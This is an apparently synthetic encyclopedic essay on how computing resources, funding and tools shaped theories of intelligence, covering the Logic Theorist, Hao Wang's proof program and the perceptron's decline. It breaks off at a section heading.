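# How the resources of AI researchers have shaped their theories of intelligence

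## How resources can influence a theory

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines that can reason, perceive, use language and act as intelligent beings do. AI researchers have disagreed about what intelligence is since the field began in the 1950s. Their resources have also been very unequal, ranging from a single small computer to data centres costing billions of dollars. Historians, psychologists and some AI researchers have asked whether these resources shaped researchers' views of intelligence.

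A material constraint is a limit that a research community's computers, money, data, staff or funders place on what it can do. A theory of intelligence is an account of what intelligence consists of, and so of how a machine could have it. Many researchers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. An AGI pathway belief is a view about which line of work will lead to AGI, and how soon. A person's pathway belief need not follow from their theory of intelligence. For example, someone may think that human thought is fundamentally logical and still expect a quite different method to lead to AGI first, because it is cheaper to build or easier to fund.

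Symbolic AI treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules. For example, a program given the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, could derive that Ann is Carla's grandmother. People write the facts and rules, and the program searches for a chain of steps that leads from them to an answer. According to Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), this approach dominated mainstream research from the 1960s to the mid-1980s.

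A neural network is a system of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections, an approach also called connectionism. A network can learn to recognise handwritten digits from thousands of labelled images, without anyone writing rules about loops and strokes. After each batch of images, a training procedure shifts the connection strengths slightly to reduce the error. A "deep" network has several layers of units between input and output. Most of the arithmetic consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Computers differ greatly in how fast they do this, so whether a network looks promising can depend on the machine that runs it.

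### Five routes from resources to belief

Resources can affect what researchers believe in at least five ways.

- Some ideas cannot be tried. A theory that nobody can test on the available machines gathers no successes, and researchers may take the lack of results for failure. Hooker's example is the deep neural network: training one on the general-purpose processors of the 1980s quickly exhausted the rate at which they could fetch data from memory.
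- Familiar tools suggest theories. Psychologists who ran statistical tests every day came to describe seeing and hearing as statistical tests.
- Funders select people and projects. Thinking Machines, which made an unusual parallel computer in the 1980s, went bankrupt after its initial money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, dried up.
- Richer programmes produce more evidence. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, who work at Google DeepMind, point out on the blog Computer Architecture Today that if a cloud company has a thousand AI chips standing idle, research that fits those chips is more likely to get done.
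- Researchers justify what they already do. The historian Loren Graham (1985), in *The Socio-political Roots of Boris Hessen*, argues that Hessen, a Soviet physicist who was defending relativity theory against ideological attack, wrote a famous Marxist account of Newton partly to support that defence and partly to strengthen his own political position.

Only some of these influences require anyone to change their mind. If a field has ten researchers, five on each side of a question, and a funder stops funding the five on one side, the field can become unanimous without any individual changing their view. This is a selection effect, a shift in a community's average belief caused by who enters, stays or gets money. Resources also affect what evidence is available. A rich programme's experimental results are real, but a poorer rival may have none to compare with them.

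### How statistical tests became a theory of perception

The most detailed argument about tools concerns psychology. Gerd Gigerenzer (1991), in *From Tools to Theories*, proposed that the methods scientists use to check theories can become the source of new ones. Gigerenzer (2020), in *How to Explain Behavior?*, restated the argument in two steps. In discovery, scientists draw new analogies and concepts from a tool that has become part of their daily practice. In acceptance, other scientists are more likely to take up the new concepts if they also use the tool. Gigerenzer limits the argument to a group of theories of cognition from the second half of the twentieth century, including the computer model of the mind that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon put forward in the late 1950s.

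His main example is the detection of faint sounds and small differences. From the early nineteenth century, psychologists held that a person detects a tone, for example, when its effect on the nervous system exceeds a fixed threshold. In the mid-1950s W. P. Tanner, John Swets and others instead proposed signal detection theory, which has the same form as the method of hypothesis testing that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had developed. A statistician using that method calculates how probable the data are under each of two hypotheses and divides one probability by the other. If the ratio passes a cutoff, the statistician accepts one hypothesis, and otherwise the other. The choice of cutoff balances two possible mistakes, accepting an effect that is absent and missing one that is present.

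Signal detection theory places this procedure inside the listener. On each trial the ear supplies a noisy quantity x, and the listener answers "yes, there was a tone" when

p(x | tone and noise) / p(x | noise alone) > β

where β is the listener's criterion. If tones and silences are equally common and both mistakes equally bad, the best β is 1. A listener who dreads missing a tone will set β lower, and will pay for it with more false alarms.

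Signal detection theory changed what psychologists measured. In an invented example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, two people try to tell faces they have studied from new ones. One answers "old" to 84% of the studied faces and 16% of the new faces. The other answers "old" to 98% of the studied faces and 50% of the new ones. The first person gets 84% of the answers right and the second gets 74%. The theory instead scores them by d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Both score about 2, which means that their memories are equally good and the second person is more willing to say "old".

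Gigerenzer's first evidence that psychologists' statistical habits influenced the theory is the dates. The statistical techniques had existed since the 1920s, but experimental psychologists took little interest in them before 1940. By 1955, more than 80% of the experimental articles in leading journals used them. Tanner called his model a "Neyman-Pearson" detector, and his unpublished flowcharts included a drawing of a little statistician at work in the brain. Tanner and Swets admitted in 1954 that the theory seemed inconsistent with much of the existing data, so new data did not prompt it.

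Gigerenzer also looks at people who came close to the idea too early. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone published a model of perceptual judgment with the same mathematical form, including two overlapping distributions, but neither he nor his followers added a criterion or a weighing of errors. In the early 1940s Egon Brunswik, at Berkeley, began to describe the perceiver as an intuitive statistician who calculated correlations. Correlation was the tool of a rival branch of psychology, and experimental psychologists mostly rejected the idea. One of them, Ernest Hilgard, wrote that "Correlation is an instrument of the devil".

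A theory can also reflect how researchers in a field customarily use a tool. In 1967 Harold Kelley proposed that ordinary people find causes by unconsciously performing an analysis of variance, a test that about 70% of experimental articles already used. Psychologists used such tests to reject hypotheses while trusting the data. Nineteenth-century astronomers had used similar tests to reject suspect observations while trusting the theory. Gigerenzer suggests that if Kelley had worked among those astronomers, his theory would have described ordinary people as trusting their expectations and doubting the evidence. Because the mathematics permits both uses, the match between Kelley's theory and psychologists' practice is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between the test and the theory alone.

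The history of signal detection theory only partly fits this account. Aiping Xiong and Robert Proctor (2018), in *Information Processing*, quote an early exposition that gives problems in radar as the motive for the theory, and the first papers appeared in an engineering journal. The Association for Psychological Science, in its profile *John Swets*, also credits Swets with borrowing the idea from radar experts of the Second World War. The theory also differed from the statistics psychologists used every day. Xiong and Proctor cite a review which found that psychologists mostly followed R. A. Fisher, whose tests never lead to accepting the hypothesis of no effect, while signal detection theory requires a choice between two hypotheses. This evidence weakens the discovery step. The acceptance step has better support, because Brunswik's colleagues rejected the idea of a statistical mind in the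 1940s and their successors welcomed it twenty years later. But psychology may by then have been ready for both the tests and the theory, without one causing the other.

Many tools have never inspired a theory. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2011), in *¿Herramientas=teorías=datos?*, give as examples the clocks that psychologists used to time reactions and, more recently, brain scanners. They also describe how a tool can mislead researchers when they come to prefer theories that match it and then support those theories with data that only the same tool can produce.

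### The hardware lottery

Hooker makes a related argument about AI itself. She defines a hardware lottery as a case in which a research idea wins because it suits the available software and hardware, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her early example is the analytical engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837 but never built, having had difficulty making parts with the necessary precision. Engineers rediscovered the stored program, memory and conditional branching about a century after his design, once they had vacuum tubes, which had been developed for radio and radar.

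The lottery concerns which ideas succeed, not which ones researchers believe. Babbage's case shows that a sound idea can go unbuilt for a century for lack of parts, but not that anyone adopted a rival theory of computation in the meantime. Hardware shapes belief only if researchers see an idea fail and blame the idea instead of the machine. Hooker thinks this happened to neural networks, which did better once researchers began to train them on graphics processors. She concedes that, for any such claim, "it is hard to model the counterfactual" of how the idea would have done on other hardware. Developing a new chip to find out would take two to three years and 30 to 80 million dollars, she estimates.

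### When belief comes first, or the theory is simply better

A belief about which methods will succeed can also attract resources. Hooker notes that a new chip makes economic sense only if it will be used for more than three years, so designers build for methods they expect to last. They have optimised chips for multiplying matrices because they are confident that neural networks will remain in use. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe a resulting loop in which chips suit certain algorithms, those algorithms come to dominate, and companies then build even more specialised chips for them. Partway through such a loop, resources and belief rise together, so an observer cannot tell from that which came first.

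An alternative to every explanation of this kind is that researchers favoured a theory because the evidence for it was better. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg raise this possibility for deep learning, the training of deep neural networks. They write that if the best methods are those that improve most with added compute (the amount of calculation available for training or running a system), then deep learning "won fair and square". But they doubt that the matter is settled, since researchers with only one kind of machine may never learn what they have missed.

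Resources and merit can both explain a theory's success. Money may decide which theory gets a proper test, and the theory may then pass on its merits. Signal detection theory separates good memory from a readiness to say "old" in a recognition test, whether its inventors got the idea from radar or from statistics. But unequal resources weaken the comparison between theories. If the rivals never had a fair test, the winner's results are still good evidence that it works, but much weaker evidence that the rivals would have failed.

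Historians of science have argued over such explanations for almost a century. At a congress in London in 1931, Hessen traced Newton's physics to the economy of seventeenth-century England, where shipping, mining and artillery all raised problems in mechanics. Graham names G. N. Clark, A. R. Hall and R. S. Westfall among Hessen's sharpest critics. Gideon Freudenthal and Peter McLaughlin, who edited the papers in Hessen and Grossmann (2009), *The Social and Economic Roots of the Scientific Revolution*, read Hessen as arguing that existing machines gave scientists something to study, whatever their motives, and that where machines were missing, as heat engines were, the matching science of thermodynamics did not develop. They think many opponents attacked a different claim, that scientists studied mechanics in order to improve technology. In 1971 Paul Forman offered a cultural explanation rather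 than a material one, linking German physicists' readiness to give up strict causality to the country's anti-scientific mood after the First World War. CERN Courier's *Weimar Culture and Quantum Mechanics* (2012) credits him with showing this connection. One objection is that physicists did not routinely tie quantum theory to the failure of causality until after 1927. According to the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine, in *An Empirico-Critical Examination of “Vienna Indeterminism”*, historians never cite Forman's essay without "some signaling of reservations".

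### Three questions to ask of each case

Three questions help distinguish these possibilities, and they apply equally well to a 1950s program and to the AI companies of 2026.

If a constraint produced a belief, the constraint should come first, and the belief should weaken once the constraint lifts. If the belief came first and the money followed, the belief influenced the funding. Timing can rule out an explanation more easily than it can establish one, because many things change in the same decade.

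Researchers sometimes cite resources as a reason for their choices in letters, memoirs and funding applications, stating plainly that a machine was too small or that a sponsor wanted something else. Such testimony is most useful when researchers could not try an idea, since they have little reason to hide that. It is poor evidence of self-justification, which people seldom notice in themselves. It also misses much of funders' influence, because researchers who lost their funding may have left the field and written nothing.

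Comparing researchers who had different resources is the closest history comes to a controlled experiment. If researchers with large and small computers, or with military and commercial sponsors, reached the same view, their resources explain little of it and the plain alternative becomes more likely. If their views differed according to their resources, the case for influence is stronger, although the groups usually differ in other ways too. For example, Brunswik used a different statistical tool from his American colleagues, but he had also trained in a German-speaking tradition in which psychologists had not split into two camps over method.

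## The Logic Theorist and the small computers of the 1950s

The Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, searched for proofs in propositional logic, the part of logic that deals with words such as "not", "or" and "implies". Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon developed it between 1955 and 1957 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force. They later argued that people solve problems in much the same way, by searching selectively through possible steps. The program ran on a very small computer, and its limits may have helped to suggest this theory.

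The Logic Theorist ran on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) reports that the machine's fast memory held 4,096 words of 40 bits, or about 20 kilobytes, and that slower magnetic drums held another 9,216 words. JOHNNIAC carried out about 15,000 operations a second. Some of this memory and time went to an interpreter, a second program that translated the Logic Theorist's instructions as it ran.

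### How the program searched for a proof

The Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. A proof in *Principia* starts from a few axioms and applies fixed rules. At any point the rules allow many steps, but few of them lead toward the theorem.

The Logic Theorist started from the formula it had to prove and worked backwards. Newell and colleagues give the example of "p implies p", where p is any statement. The program already had in memory the axioms "(p or p) implies p" and "p implies (q or p)", and the theorem "p implies (p or p)".

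1. Substitution. The program looked for a stored formula that would turn into "p implies p" if it replaced some of the letters. It found none.
2. Detachment. If "A implies B" is known, proving A is enough to prove B. The program put "not-p" in place of q in the second axiom, which gave "p implies (not-p or p)". In *Principia*, "not-p or p" is another way of writing "p implies p", so the program now had "p implies (p implies p)". It only had to prove p. But p can be any statement, true or false, so this was a dead end.
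3. Chaining. If a implies b and b implies c, then a implies c. The program knew that p implies "p or p", so it only had to prove that "p or p" implies p. It tried substitution on this new problem, found the first axiom, and had its proof.

These methods are heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing success. The program used another heuristic to choose which stored formulas to try. It compared each formula with the goal on simple features, such as the number of different letters, and attempted substitution only in the similar ones, about a tenth of the list.

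Newell, Shaw and Simon contrasted the Logic Theorist with what they called the British Museum algorithm, which generates every possible proof until one ends in the desired theorem. If ten steps are legal at each point, there are ten billion possible sequences of ten steps. They estimated that the algorithm would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

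*Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) reports the program's first trials. The three researchers gave it the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*, in order, and let it use each theorem it had proved in later proofs. It proved 38. About half of the proofs took less than a minute and most of the others took one to five minutes, but a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. The time rose sharply with each extra step in a proof. The logician Hao Wang, in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960), quotes their explanation that most of the 14 failures occurred because the program ran out of time or memory. The program took 12 minutes to prove Theorem 2.45, and it stopped after 23 minutes on Theorem 2.31 without finding a proof.

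JOHNNIAC therefore limited what the program could prove, but the program would have needed selective search even on a somewhat larger computer. With ten choices at each step, a machine a thousand times faster can search exhaustively only three steps further in the same time.

### From a program to a theory of thought

Newell and colleagues admitted that they had built the Logic Theorist to prove theorems and had not fitted it to data about people. But they believed from the start that a workable program would need many of the processes that people use. In 1958 they presented the Logic Theorist as a theory of human problem solving, arguing that a program can explain behaviour by specifying the steps that produce it.

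Their evidence included the program's response to hints. With only the axioms in memory, it failed to prove Theorem 2.12. When they added one earlier theorem, it found a proof in 15 minutes, and with all the earlier theorems it needed about ten seconds. People also find a problem easier after solving the right preliminary ones. Extra theorems could also slow the program down. It spent about 45 minutes on Theorem 2.48 when it had all the earlier theorems, because it explored many blind alleys, but only 15 minutes when it had the axioms and one useful theorem. These resemblances are loose, and the researchers acknowledged that a detailed comparison with people would need new experiments. They relied most on the fact that the program could do the task at all, when nobody had specified another program that could.

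They denied that the theory depended on computers. A program describes behaviour as an equation describes an electrical circuit, they argued, and people could have written such programs even if computers had never existed. Yet Simon later acknowledged that one feature of the theory had come from computers. He was discussing EPAM, a program that simulated how people memorise material. Computers of the time worked serially, doing one thing after another. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, quote his comment that "it was natural to hypothesize the same seriality in human beings". He therefore designed EPAM so that the amount it learned was roughly proportional to the time it spent.

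Newell and Simon gave their theory its most general form in a 1975 lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds structures of symbols and has processes for creating, changing, copying and destroying them. Their physical symbol system hypothesis was that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". This means that anything with general intelligence will turn out to be a symbol system, and that any large enough symbol system can be organised to have general intelligence. By general intelligence they meant the same range of ability that people have.

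The second hypothesis in Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture is that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search. They argued that search must be selective because resources are limited, and no real system, human or mechanical, can explore every branch of a tree that grows exponentially. They added that a system which can do only a little at any moment might as well do one thing at a time, and treated "limited resource" and "serial" as practically the same. That step is weak, because a system with many slow parts working at once also has limited resources, and Newell and Simon themselves credited the human eye and ear with built-in parallel processing.

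The lecture also describes how computer memory contributed to the idea of a symbol. To build the Logic Theorist and similar programs, the RAND group invented list processing, in which an item in a list can be the address of another list. Newell and Simon recalled that the idea "took its cue" from random access memory, where a program can go straight to any location if it has the address. The address gave them a physical example of a symbol that stands for something else. The historian Stephanie Dick (2013) argues in *Reformalism* that moving logical expressions from *Principia* into JOHNNIAC changed the character of mathematical objects and practices, largely because of the material details of the computers and the research culture of the Cold War.

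### Which came first

Gigerenzer and his fellow psychologist Daniel Goldstein presented Newell and Simon's theory as a case of a tool turning into a theory, and sent Simon their manuscript. They report that Simon learned to program an IBM 701 in the summer of 1954, and later that summer began to think of people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. Simon replied "right on!" and agreed that the computer had been the crucial new thing, but he found their case "a bit too one-sided". In his view, only people already trying to describe human information processing could have thought of using a computer that way. He and his colleagues had been doing so at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where they studied organisations, and at RAND, where they studied an Air Force early warning station. Without that work, he thought, they would have missed the possibility, as the engineers and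 mathematicians had.

The dates support Simon on the importance of limits. In *Simon and the Sirens*, the historian Lorraine Daston traces Simon's theory of bounded rationality to his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. The theory holds that people lack the information and calculating power to find the best option, so they look for one that is good enough. As a young man, Simon had studied budgets in Milwaukee's recreation department, where managers started from the previous year's figures and made small changes. Newell had learned about heuristics from the mathematician George Pólya, who taught them as a method for human students. The idea of getting by with limited resources therefore came from management and teaching, before the Logic Theorist. The idea of thought as symbol manipulation fits Gigerenzer and Goldstein's account better, since Simon reached it within weeks or months of learning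 to program.

Other researchers with similar machines drew different conclusions. In 1954 the logician Martin Davis wrote a program for the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, whose design JOHNNIAC followed. Davis (2001), in *The Early History of Automated Deduction*, recalls that it used a procedure that can settle any statement about the addition of whole numbers, and that its great triumph was proving that the sum of two even numbers is even. In his letters, Simon also mentions John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who independently thought of using computers for symbolic processes but modelled their programs on formal logic. Conversely, Newell and colleagues cite the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had built on earlier German psychology to explain the thinking of chess players in terms similar to theirs. These cases suggest that whether researchers chose heuristics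 or logic depended more on their background than on the size of their machine.

### Hao Wang's faster method

In the summer of 1958 Wang wrote a program that proved the same theorems without heuristics. Theorem 2.45 states that if "p or q" is false, then p is false. Wang's program put the assumption to the left of an arrow and the conclusion to the right, and then removed the logical words one at a time:

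1. not-(p or q) → not-p
2. → not-p, p or q
3. p → p or q
4. p → p, q

Each line means that if everything on the left is true, at least one thing on the right is true. When a formula loses its "not", it moves to the other side of the arrow. In the last line p appears on both sides, so the line must be true, and so must the theorem. Each step removes one logical word, so the procedure always ends, either in a proof or in a counterexample.

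Wang ran the program on an IBM 704 at an IBM laboratory. It proved more than 200 theorems from *Principia* in about 37 minutes, of which less than three were spent calculating and the rest reading and printing. The 52 theorems in the Logic Theorist's trial together took less than five minutes. Theorem 2.45 took about three seconds, compared with 12 minutes on JOHNNIAC, and Theorem 2.31, which the Logic Theorist had failed to prove, took about six seconds.

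The IBM 704 was faster than JOHNNIAC, but not nearly fast enough to explain these differences. The method also didn't need a large memory. The program was about 1,000 lines long, and in a proof of some 16,000 lines it never had to keep more than 13 waiting lines in memory. By Wang's figures, the program would have taken up about half of JOHNNIAC's fast memory. Newell, Shaw and Simon could probably have used a systematic method on the machine they had. Davis thinks they did not know that the logician Emil Post had in effect supplied one in 1921.

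Wang concluded that Newell and Simon's approach had a "fundamental inadequacy", though he conceded that they would call the comparison unfair. Davis thinks Wang had not quite understood that they were trying to imitate how a person looks for a proof. But he adds that they invited the criticism by writing as if the British Museum algorithm were the only alternative to heuristics. Wang's result also weakened their psychological argument, which relied on there being no other program that could do the task. In 1975 Newell and Simon were still citing the lack of specific rival hypotheses as evidence for their own.

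Heuristics could still be useful despite this result. In Wang's method, each additional logical word can double the length of the proof, and one theorem with 13 of them produced the 16,000 lines. In systems that can also express "all" and "some", no procedure can settle every statement. Wang accepted that partial strategies might be needed there, but wanted to postpone the question until researchers reached such cases, which they soon did. Resolution, a systematic method that the logician J. A. Robinson published in 1965, could generate many thousands of formulas without reaching a proof, so researchers had to find good rules for choosing what to try next. According to Davis, the most successful programs eventually drew on both approaches.

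Chess later tested Simon's preference for selective search. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and he expected it to use the heuristics of expert players. In 1975 he and Newell still considered brute-force search unpromising for chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly through speed of calculation. Faster hardware had undermined Simon's belief about how to build a strong chess program, but it had little bearing on his theory of human thought, because people cannot examine millions of positions. Simon had made this distinction in his 1991 memoir, writing that he and Newell had wanted to simulate human problem solving, not just show how computers could solve hard problems.

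### Psychologists and the personal computer

Most psychologists were slow to accept that thinking is computation. Gigerenzer and Goldstein attribute this to the psychologists' lack of experience with computers. One of their examples is Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller favoured the new psychology. In 1965–66 the centre's computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. As late as 1969 the centre had run no simulations of thought. Simon found Gigerenzer and Goldstein's explanation convincing, and wrote that personal computers had "made all the difference".

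Funding and the presence of the theory's inventors were not enough to convert most of the younger psychologists in Simon's own department. From about 1961, Simon and two colleagues had money from the US National Institute of Mental Health for computer simulation, and they urged these psychologists to join in. Simon recalled that most of them "did not become believers" and stayed as close to behaviourism as they dared.

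The timing also counts against personal computers as an explanation for the theory's spread. Apple sold its first machines in 1976 and 1977. Simon estimated that the number of researchers in the new psychology at Carnegie Mellon doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979. In their 1975 lecture, Newell and Simon already described information processing as the leading point of view in cognitive psychology. They had an interest in saying so, but if they were even roughly right, the theory had won over much of the field before personal computers could help spread it.

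## Perceptrons and the first defeat of neural networks

Newell and Simon's theory had a rival almost from the start. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, proposed the perceptron, a neural network that learns to sort images into categories. Other groups soon built similar machines, but the main groups stopped working on them in about 1965 or 1966. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the limits of these networks. Many AI researchers took it as proof that neural networks had no future.

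The perceptron researchers had less money and poorer access to computers than the leading symbolic AI groups. They also faced a technical problem that none of them could solve. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed researchers from both sides and two of the officials who had funded them. His interviews contain evidence for both explanations of the perceptron's defeat.

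### How a perceptron learns

Rosenblatt wanted to model the brain, whose finer connections he believed were largely random. His Mark 1 machine had a "retina" of 400 light sensors. Fixed, mostly random connections ran from the sensors to 512 association units. Adjustable connections ran from these to eight response units, which gave the machine's answer.

Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly it affects the next unit. A response unit adds up the weights of its active inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold, θ:

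w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≥ θ

Here each x is 1 if that input is active and 0 if it is not. During training, someone shows the machine a pattern and compares its response with the right answer. If they match, nothing changes. If a unit stays silent when it should have fired, the weight of every active input goes up by a small fixed amount and the threshold goes down by the same amount. If the unit fires when it should have stayed silent, the weights of the active inputs go down and the threshold goes up, again by that amount.

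For example, suppose a unit has two inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 1. It fires if either input is active. To teach it to fire only when both are active, the trainer presents the first input alone. The total is 1, so the unit wrongly fires. With a step of 0.5, the first weight falls to 0.5 and the threshold rises to 1.5. The unit now gives the right answer in all four cases, because the total reaches 1.5 only when both inputs are active.

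Rosenblatt's perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that if any setting of the weights gives the right answer for every training pattern, this rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections. Minsky did not believe this at first, and later said that he had "a tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for guessing it. But the theorem does not guarantee that a suitable setting exists, and it puts no practical limit on how long training will take.

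In July 1958 Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulated perceptron to reporters in Washington. After seeing 30 or 40 squares, it correctly identified whether a square was on the left or right of a card in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine eventually to walk, talk and "be conscious of its existence". The perceptron judged similarity by how much two images overlapped on its retina, so it could not recognise a square in a place where it had never seen one. Rosenblatt acknowledged this limit in print from 1958.

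### What a single layer cannot do

Some classifications are impossible for a network with only one layer of adjustable connections. The simplest is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is active. A single unit that computed it would have to meet four conditions:

1. With neither input active, it stays silent: 0 < θ
2. With only the first active, it fires: w₁ ≥ θ
3. With only the second active, it fires: w₂ ≥ θ
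4. With both active, it stays silent: w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding conditions 2 and 3 gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is greater than zero, w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ. This contradicts condition 4, so no amount of training can find weights that satisfy all the conditions.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit fires only when both inputs are active, and its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2. Each input also connects directly to the output unit with a weight of 1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. When one input is active, the output unit receives a total of 1 and fires. When both are active, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and does not fire. Researchers already knew this in 1969. Olazaran cites a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks and recommended adding layers.

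Minsky and Papert asked how such limits grow with the size of the retina. They thought a perceptron was interesting only if each association unit received input from a small part of the image and the network combined these simple local measurements to reach its answer. In the Mark 1, a unit received at most 40 connections from the 400 sensors. Minsky and Papert proved that some tasks are impossible under such a restriction.

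One of these tasks is parity, deciding whether the number of active points is odd or even. With two points, parity is exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit receives connections from every point on the retina, however large the retina is.

Another is connectedness, deciding whether a figure is all in one piece. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron for this task would need units that each took input from many hundreds of points. Minsky and Papert also gave a simple proof that a perceptron cannot do the task if each unit takes input from only a small circle of the retina. The proof uses four long figures that differ only at their ends. The first figure is disconnected. Changing either end alone makes it connected, but changing both leaves it disconnected. No unit takes input from both ends, so each change adds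 a fixed amount to the response unit's total, whatever happens at the other end. The two ends therefore act like the two inputs in exclusive-or, and the same contradiction follows.

An ordinary computer program can test connectedness easily. It marks one black point, then its black neighbours, then their neighbours, until it finds no more. If any black point remains unmarked, the figure is in more than one piece. Minsky and Papert stressed that a serial computer needed very little memory for this.

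David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* showed two patterns, one connected and one not, and Block wrote that it was virtually impossible to tell by eye which was which. He argued that a machine that did this easily would be a less convincing model of human perception. The proofs remain valid and count heavily against the perceptron as a general-purpose machine, but Block's reply makes them count much less against it as a model of the eye and brain.

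Minsky and Papert had no comparable proof for networks with several adjustable layers. They wrote only that there was no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over, and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They acknowledged that someone might discover a powerful learning theorem for such networks. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) complained that AI researchers had read the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad, although more than half of it described surprising things that perceptrons could do. By then neural networks had become popular again, which gave Papert a reason to play down the book's hostility. But he also conceded that the book had misleadingly suggested that single-layer networks were the heart of the approach.

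### The problem of several layers

The perceptron rule does not extend to hidden units, because the training examples give the correct response only for the output unit. When the network makes a mistake, there is no obvious way to decide which of the earlier weights to change.

The three main neural network groups in the United States all tried to solve this problem. In 1962 Rosenblatt listed it among 15 open questions about perceptrons. At Stanford University, the engineer Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff developed another learning rule for single-layer networks in 1960. Widrow's group built a machine with 1,000 adjustable weights. The group could train a first layer if the second was fixed, but could not reliably train both. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". He turned to adaptive antennas, where his rule worked well, and other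 engineers used it to remove echoes from telephone lines.

The third group was at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a separate organisation in nearby Menlo Park. Led by Charles Rosen, it built a machine called Minos with 6,600 adjustable weights. Rosen remembered how to train several layers as the group's most critical unsolved problem. Nils Nilsson, the group's main theorist, worked on it but made little progress. He thought neural networks might still have some use in the future, but that the group had taken them about as far as it could.

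### Money and computers

Military money had helped to create the perceptron. Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) write in *perceptron* that the Office of Naval Research (ONR) began funding Rosenblatt in July 1957. The ONR spent $40,000 on the project in 1958 and, according to press reports, planned to spend $100,000 in 1959. Dobson and Mosteirin argue that the Cold War priorities of the US Department of Defense shaped early machine learning more than anything else did, because the armed forces wanted machines that could interpret aerial photographs.

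Symbolic AI soon had a much richer sponsor. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, told Olazaran that ONR could offer about $40,000 or $50,000 in the 1960s. ARPA, as DARPA was then called, could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. James Fleck, cited by Olazaran, estimated that ARPA supplied about 75% of US funding for AI over the ten years from 1964. It concentrated this money on a few centres, chiefly MIT, Carnegie and Stanford. Denicoff said Rosenblatt never attracted ARPA's money because he was not offering a large practical benefit.

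The size of the gap is uncertain. Denicoff was recalling the sums about 20 years afterwards. At a tribute after Rosenblatt's death in 1971, Richard O'Brien, the head of his division at Cornell University, said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year only a few years earlier, but this figure may include his other work, such as experiments on memory in rats. Both men remembered Rosenblatt as short of money by the end of the 1960s. O'Brien blamed the cuts on the Mansfield Amendment, which limited military funding to research directly relevant to a military need. The amendment applied to the Pentagon's budget for 1970, too late to explain why the other groups stopped in the mid-1960s.

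Computers were also unequally distributed. The ARPA-funded centres had some of the few machines available for AI research, while SRI's group did not get one until June 1964, four years into the Minos project. Rosen recalled that before then the group could not simulate a network and had to build every part from scratch. Dobson and Mosteirin report that the Cornell laboratory had an IBM 704, and that Rosenblatt had to simulate the perceptron on a computer of this kind before he could build it, so Rosen was mistaken in thinking that Rosenblatt had been in the same position. Rosenblatt preferred special hardware partly because he thought conventional computers were a poor model of the brain.

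That preference tied the perceptron to analogue technology, which represents numbers as continuous physical quantities such as voltages. In the Mark 1, a small electric motor turned a variable resistor to set each weight, and 512 weights filled a room. Widrow changed the resistance of his weights by electroplating, and SRI used magnetic cores. By about 1965 digital computers had become so much faster and easier to program that most customers preferred them to analogue ones. Olazaran argues that this strengthened symbolic AI, which had grown up with the digital computer. Researchers could also simulate neural networks on digital machines, but many thought it wasteful to make a serial computer imitate a parallel one.

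When the US Army's funding for Minos ended in 1966, the SRI group switched from neural networks to symbolic AI. It hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, who taught the others to program in LISP, the field's main language. They then proposed a mobile robot, later named Shakey, that would plan its actions using a symbolic model of its surroundings. Rosen said that it took eighteen months to two years to persuade ARPA to pay for it, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons. He said the group made the switch because the money was running out and because each further advance was getting harder. His account therefore supports both explanations, but doesn't show whether either reason would have been enough alone.

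### Interpretative flexibility and closure

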